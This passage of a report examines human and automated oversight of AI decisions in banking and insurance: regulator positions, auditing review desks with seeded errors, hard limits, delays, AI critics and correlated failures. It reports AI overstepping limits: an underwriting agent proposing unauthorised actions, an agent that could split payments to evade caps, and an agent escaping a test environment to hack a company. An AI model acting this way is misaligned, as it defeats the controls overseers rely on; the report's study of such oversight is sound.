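Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough to contain the risks of AI. Other officials go further. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article, executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard setter, think checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. For example, a head of lending would be responsible for the rate of wrongly refused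 loans, whether or not an officer had signed each refusal.

The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance predicts a similar change. By 2030, people will increasingly set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee outcomes while AI agents do the tasks, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*.

The FSB has both warned about the limits of human oversight and asked for more of it. Its June draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene, according to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* took the draft as a sign that human review was reaching its limits. But the final version, in October, asked for more human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear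 triggers that make an agent seek approval, as Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Hardly anyone in this debate proposes removing human approval entirely, so the disagreement is about which actions need it.

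In June, members of the AI Consortium, which had discussed kill switches in February, observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical in every context, according to minutes published by the Bank of England. They suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unfamiliar inputs to see how its system responds. That can expose a weakness before launch, but it can't show whether the software wrongly refused a particular customer.

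### What a person on each case can notice

People accountable for a whole process mostly track error rates. A head of lending may know that 2% of refusals are wrong and that the rate is falling, but not know that one of this week's applicants was refused because the software misread her payslip. If nobody opens her file, nobody at the bank can notice the mistake. This is the best reason to have a person review each case, and it holds even when the error rate is low, because a low rate doesn't help the applicant who was wrongly refused.

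Some unjust decisions don't count as errors in a firm's statistics. When Cigna's software rejected the claim for Nick van Terheyden's blood test, it may have applied the insurer's list of codes exactly as written. An outside doctor found the test justified only after reading his medical record.

However, this argument holds only if the person has the file, and the time and authority to act on it. The FSB wrote in its June draft that oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". If Cigna's doctors signed refusals without opening files, as former employees said, patients would lose nothing without those signatures, but they would lose a great deal if an insurer removed a doctor who reads the record. A firm should therefore measure what its reviewers catch before deciding whether it can do without their approval.

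How a bank uses the time it saves also matters, as it does with compliance alerts. In the earlier example, a bank that stopped approving every decision would free 84 hours of staff time a day, but making an executive responsible for the process doesn't guarantee that the bank would use those hours for better checks.

### Sorting cases by harm and reversibility

A firm can require human approval only for cases where a mistake would cause serious, irreversible harm. The table shows one way to sort cases.

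| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small harm | Refusing a higher card limit: software decides, and people check a sample | Small payment to a new recipient: software decides, and the payment waits |
| Large harm | Pausing a business account: software decides, and a person reviews it within the hour | Refusing urgent medical care: a person decides first |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes three more criteria: how quickly someone must act, how easy the result is to verify, and whether an adversary is likely to interfere. Ghanem developed them for software security, but they suit banking well. A money launderer is an adversary, so a small payment may deserve more attention than its size suggests.

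The FSB's triggers follow the same logic, though a recommendation from regulators isn't evidence that sorting reduces harm. The main weakness is that firms judge harm one case at a time. Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its software. Each test involved little money, but adding it would have meant thousands of refusals a year. A rule that exempts small cases from review would exempt all of them. Firms should also ask how much damage one fault could do if it affected every case in a category.

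Firms and customers may also disagree about which decisions are reversible. A bank can reopen a mistaken mortgage refusal next week, but by then the applicant may have lost the house.

### Sampling approved cases and hiding the answer

People can examine a random sample of approved cases, spending more time on each than the daily queue allows. They should have the full file and preferably not know what the software or the first reviewer decided.

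Re-examinations of sampled cases found mistakes in Monzo's alerts and in the default judgments from Los Angeles. This is good evidence that sampling exposes errors that reviewers missed. It doesn't show that sampling reduces later errors, which depends on whether the firm fixes the cause. Sampling also comes too late for many affected customers.

A firm can use some of the same hours to learn how its reviewers judge cases without the software's influence, by hiding the software's answer on a random tenth of cases until reviewers have recorded their own judgment. Experiments suggest that this reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. The fraud analysts described earlier took 55% longer without the model's score, so hiding the answer on a tenth of cases would add only about 5% to the total workload.

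Once the right answers are known, the firm can also use the recorded judgments to measure how often its reviewers and the software get the same cases wrong.

Hiding the software's answer from the reviewer works less well for alerts, because a compliance analyst knows that the software flagged every case in the queue. To hide this, the bank would have to mix in customers whom the software didn't flag. Reviewing them takes more time but might also find a launderer the software missed.

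### Auditing a review desk

Suppose a team approves 10,000 automated loan decisions a month and an auditor wants to know what its approval is worth. "Wrong" here means that a decision contradicts the documents or the bank's own policy, so the auditor doesn't have to wait to see who repays. The auditor collects four figures:

| Measure | Finding | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that reviewers overrode | 20 of 10,000 (0.2%) | Reviewers corrected at most 20 errors |
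| Wrong decisions in a random sample, judged as the software made them | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | The software made about 300 errors |
| Overrides that corrected a real error | 12 of 20 | Reviewers caught about 12 of the 300, or 4% |
| Seeded errors found | 40 of 100 | Reviewers catch roughly 30% to 50% of errors like these |

The first two rows are enough for a damning result. Even if every override was right, reviewers caught at most

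20 ÷ 300 = 1 error in 15

The auditor can calculate this limit without rereading any overrides. The 3% is an estimate from a sample of 1,000, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.1% to 4.3%. Even at 2.1%, reviewers would have caught fewer than one error in ten.

The override rate means little without the error rate, which has to come from people who judged the cases independently.

To produce the last row, the auditor takes real files and changes a fact in each, such as the income the software read from a payslip, so that the recommended decision is wrong. The altered files go into the ordinary queue. If a reviewer approves one, the system must withdraw the approval before it affects anybody. The auditor must also count these cases separately, because 40 corrected altered files would otherwise raise the override count from 20 to 60 and make the reviewers look three times as alert.

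The range narrows slowly as the auditor adds seeds. If reviewers found 40% of the errors each time, the auditor would get these results:

| Seeded errors | Found | Likely range for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 23% to 59% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

A hundred seeds are therefore enough to judge a team but not its individual members. Among 12 reviewers, each would see about eight, and a reviewer who found only two might have been given difficult ones. Reviewing a hundred seeds at 8 minutes each also takes more than 13 hours of the team's time.

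Reviewers found 40% of the seeded errors but few of the real ones, probably because the seeded errors were easier to spot. Anyone who opens the payslip can see a changed income figure, while many real errors may involve forged documents or obscure policy rules. Reviewers may also have learned to recognise the planted files. A bank that reported only the 40% to its board would greatly overstate how well its reviewers catch real errors. The auditor should model the seeded errors on those found in the random sample and vary them from month to month.

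The auditor should also plant some unusual files that the software has decided correctly. Otherwise a reviewer who objects to every unusual file would get a perfect score.

### Hard limits and delays

Hard limits stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken basket of orders. Similar limits could restrain AI agents if ordinary software controls what the agents can do. The AI Consortium discussed these "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the actions of the systems around it. For example, an agent that handles refunds might propose any amount, but the payment system would reject anything above £500 and stop after 20 refunds an hour.

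A limit built into the software is safer than an instruction to the agent. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested an AI agent that recommends whether an insurer should accept a business customer. They told it not to make binding decisions, but in 7 of 25 tests of its authority, it suggested actions it had no permission to take. The suggestions could not bind the insurer, because the output format had no field for a binding action and the system recorded nothing as final until a person authorised it.

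A hard limit doesn't distinguish right decisions from wrong ones. No cap on size would catch the wrongful refusal of a $200 credit limit. A cap on the number of refusals per hour would catch a sudden fault but not a slow one. An agent might also get around a size cap by splitting a large payment into several small ones if that helped it reach its goal, much as criminals split cash deposits. Limits can also fail. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters links this incident, among others, to policymakers' concern about safeguards.

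A delay gives people time to find a fault before its results reach customers. In the earlier payslip example, the bank wrongly refused 600 applicants, at a rate of 100 a day. If each refusal had waited two days before the bank sent it, the last 200 letters would still have been in the queue when staff switched the software off:

customers spared = wrong decisions per day × days of delay = 100 × 2 = 200

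Waiting two days before an automated decision takes effect prevents harm only if someone notices the fault in that time, so the delay must be combined with monitoring or sampling. It also makes every correctly refused applicant wait two more days. A delay suits payments that are hard to recover, such as a first large transfer to a new recipient, although honest customers may need to pay quickly. For nursing care, an insurer could keep paying while a decision to stop coverage is on hold, so that the patient doesn't have to cover the bills during the check.

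### A second AI as the checker

Another AI system might be able to check recommendations when people can't check them all. Roy and Singh's underwriting agent is a useful test of this idea because it includes a critic. The agent reads an application and drafts a recommendation. The critic compares every stated fact with the documents, looks for breaches of the insurer's guidelines and tries at least one hypothetical scenario. The agent revises its draft once, and a human underwriter makes the final decision.

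One restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The agent working alone recommended ordinary restaurant rates, but with the critic it asked the insurer to find out first whether the restaurant served alcohol.

The researchers compared the agent with and without its critic on 500 cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed on the right answer:

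| | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 92% | 96% |
| Risky applicants wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Cases with invented details | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Right in the 150 most complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Computing cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic cut the number of wrong recommendations from 40 to 20. It cost 26 cents a case, much less than a second underwriter would.

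The critic's own figures look better still, as it caught 87% of genuine issues and revisions fixed 91% of the issues it flagged. Together, these rates suggest that the system repaired about 79% of issues. If wrong recommendations had fallen by the same proportion, about 8 would have remained instead of the 20 that did. The comparison is rough because an issue is not the same as a wrong recommendation. Still, either the critic was worse at finding the issues that mattered most, or its objections made some sound recommendations too cautious. A firm that buys such a checker should ask how many wrong decisions remain rather than how many issues it finds.

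The study also leaves out several things an insurer would need to know. Roy and Singh used curated cases from a dataset and describe their results as an upper limit on real-world performance. They treated the underwriters' answers as 100% accurate by definition, so the study can't show whether the system is better than a person. They didn't try a different model as the critic or ask the same agent to check its work again, so it isn't clear how much the adversarial role itself contributed.

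The researchers also do not report how many of the 20 remaining wrong recommendations the underwriters caught. Underwriters needed 5 to 10 minutes to review a recommendation, compared with about two hours to assess an application themselves. They may also check less carefully if they know that a critic has already approved the file. Suppose they would catch half of the agent's 40 errors without the critic, leaving 20. If they stopped checking once the critic was in place, the 20 errors left after its review would all get through, and the insurer would be no better off. The researchers recommend regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right.

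### Why two systems miss the same error

One applicant in the underwriting study had a daycare centre on the premises, which should have triggered a special rule, but neither the agent nor the critic fully recognised this. Both were the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with different instructions. A gap in the model's knowledge would therefore affect both roles, even if the critic is told to be sceptical.

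Ghanem gives a formula for how shared weaknesses reduce the value of a check. In words,

share of errors that escape = software's error rate × checker's miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two tend to fail on the same cases. It is zero if their failures are unrelated. Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are hard for any AI model, perhaps because the documents are handwritten:

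| | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Software's error rate | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Errors | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Share of errors the checker would miss | 5% | 55% | 10% on an average case |
| Errors missed | about 5 | about 60 | 65 |

If the bank planted errors at random among these cases, it would underestimate how many real errors escape. The checker would miss 10% of the planted errors, so the bank might expect 20 of the 200 real errors to escape. But 65 would escape, because most of the software's errors are in the cases where the checker is weakest. The covariance accounts for the difference of 45 errors, which is 0.45% of all decisions.

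To measure how strongly the checker and the software tend to fail together, the bank can divide the checker's miss rate on the software's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. Here the ratio is 32.5% ÷ 10%, or about 3.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker and the software fail independently.

The same calculation applies to human reviewers. At the review desk above, they missed at least 93% of real errors and 60% of seeded ones, a ratio of at least 1.6. Some of that gap may exist because the seeded errors were easier to spot. But Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, which is another reason to hide the verdict on some cases.

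A model from another supplier may help, but suppliers often train their models on much of the same public text. A different kind of check should help more. An ordinary rule that refers any application mentioning a daycare centre to a specialist would probably have caught the case that both AI roles missed. Such rules catch only problems that somebody has thought of, so they work better alongside an AI checker than in place of one.

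Neither kind of checker is likely to notice if the bank's policy is unfair, because both compare decisions with that policy. Ghanem leaves this judgment to people, along with accountability and the authority to halt the system as a last resort. His argument concerns software security, and he hypothesizes that AI systems fail together across all their roles. There is stronger evidence that pairs of models fail together.

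### Logs that let someone reconstruct a decision

To reopen the right cases, a firm needs to know how its software decided them. For each decision, a log should record the input data, the software version, the output, which documents the reviewer opened, and any change the reviewer made and why. In its June draft, the FSB also suggested that firms record the versions of the instructions they give to generative AI, so that they can return to an earlier configuration. It suggested logging AI agents' actions so that people can follow them live or examine them afterwards.

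Some banks have apparently begun to certify individual agents to act within set limits and to record those limits for each agent. That would help staff trace a transaction to an agent and check whether the agent was allowed to make it.

Logs prevent nothing unless someone reads them, as with Knight's 97 unread emails. The FSB also suggests logging a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can have little to do with the result, as the "what-if" tests on money-laundering alerts showed. A record of which files the agent retrieved is more reliable evidence. When a supplier runs the model, the bank may have no such record unless its contract requires one.

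### Appeals that repair more than one case

An appeal brings in the applicant, who knows the most about the case, including what their own payslip says, and has a strong reason to object. But an appeal that corrects only one file does not help other people with the same problem.

If one of the 600 wrongly refused applicants appeals, a good log lets the bank find and reopen every application from the same employer that the same version of the software processed. Overturning only the appealed refusal would leave the other 599 applicants wrongly refused.

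If the 600 people appealed as rarely as customers of US health insurers, about 0.2% of the time, there would be a 30% chance that the bank received no appeals. Appeals also can't help people who don't know about a decision, such as the subject of a suspicious activity report, and few borrowers will appeal a mistaken approval. Appeals are best used as a source of information about wrongful refusals, alongside random samples that don't depend on who complains.

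Customers also need to know when there is a decision they can contest. The FSB's draft suggested that firms might tell customers when AI could materially influence a decision, explain any right to challenge it and offer a way to request a human review. But it didn't expect firms to disclose their use of AI in every case. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which set out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*, reported that firms must communicate transparently with customers.

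### The FCA's examples and the missing field trials

British firms have complained that they don't know how existing rules apply to AI. On 19 October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) responded with examples of good and poor practice. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws them from its supervisory work, its contact with the industry and its own AI testing schemes. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones. The lawyers advise firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to have evidence ready that they meet the FCA's expectations.

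The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). This matters for AI checkers, because a bank that buys both its decision software and its checker from one supplier relies on that supplier for both the decisions and the checks on them. Enforcement may follow, since lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* say the regulator will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

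Examples of good practice show a firm what its regulator wants to see, but they aren't evidence that a control catches errors. In practice, hard limits have stopped orders, re-examination has found mistakes and appeals have reversed refusals. The case for the other controls rests on laboratory experiments, curated data or argument. None of the studies described so far was a field trial at a bank or insurer that tested sorting cases by harm, judging before seeing the answer, seeding errors, delaying decisions or adding an AI critic.

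A bank could test an AI critic fairly cheaply with a randomized trial. It would send a random half of its cases through the critic, then have independent reviewers reread a sample from each half without knowing which half each file came from. If the critic cut the share of wrong decisions reaching customers from 3% to 2%, the bank would need to reread about 3,800 files from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 8 minutes a file, that would take about 1,000 hours, or 12 working days for a team of 12.
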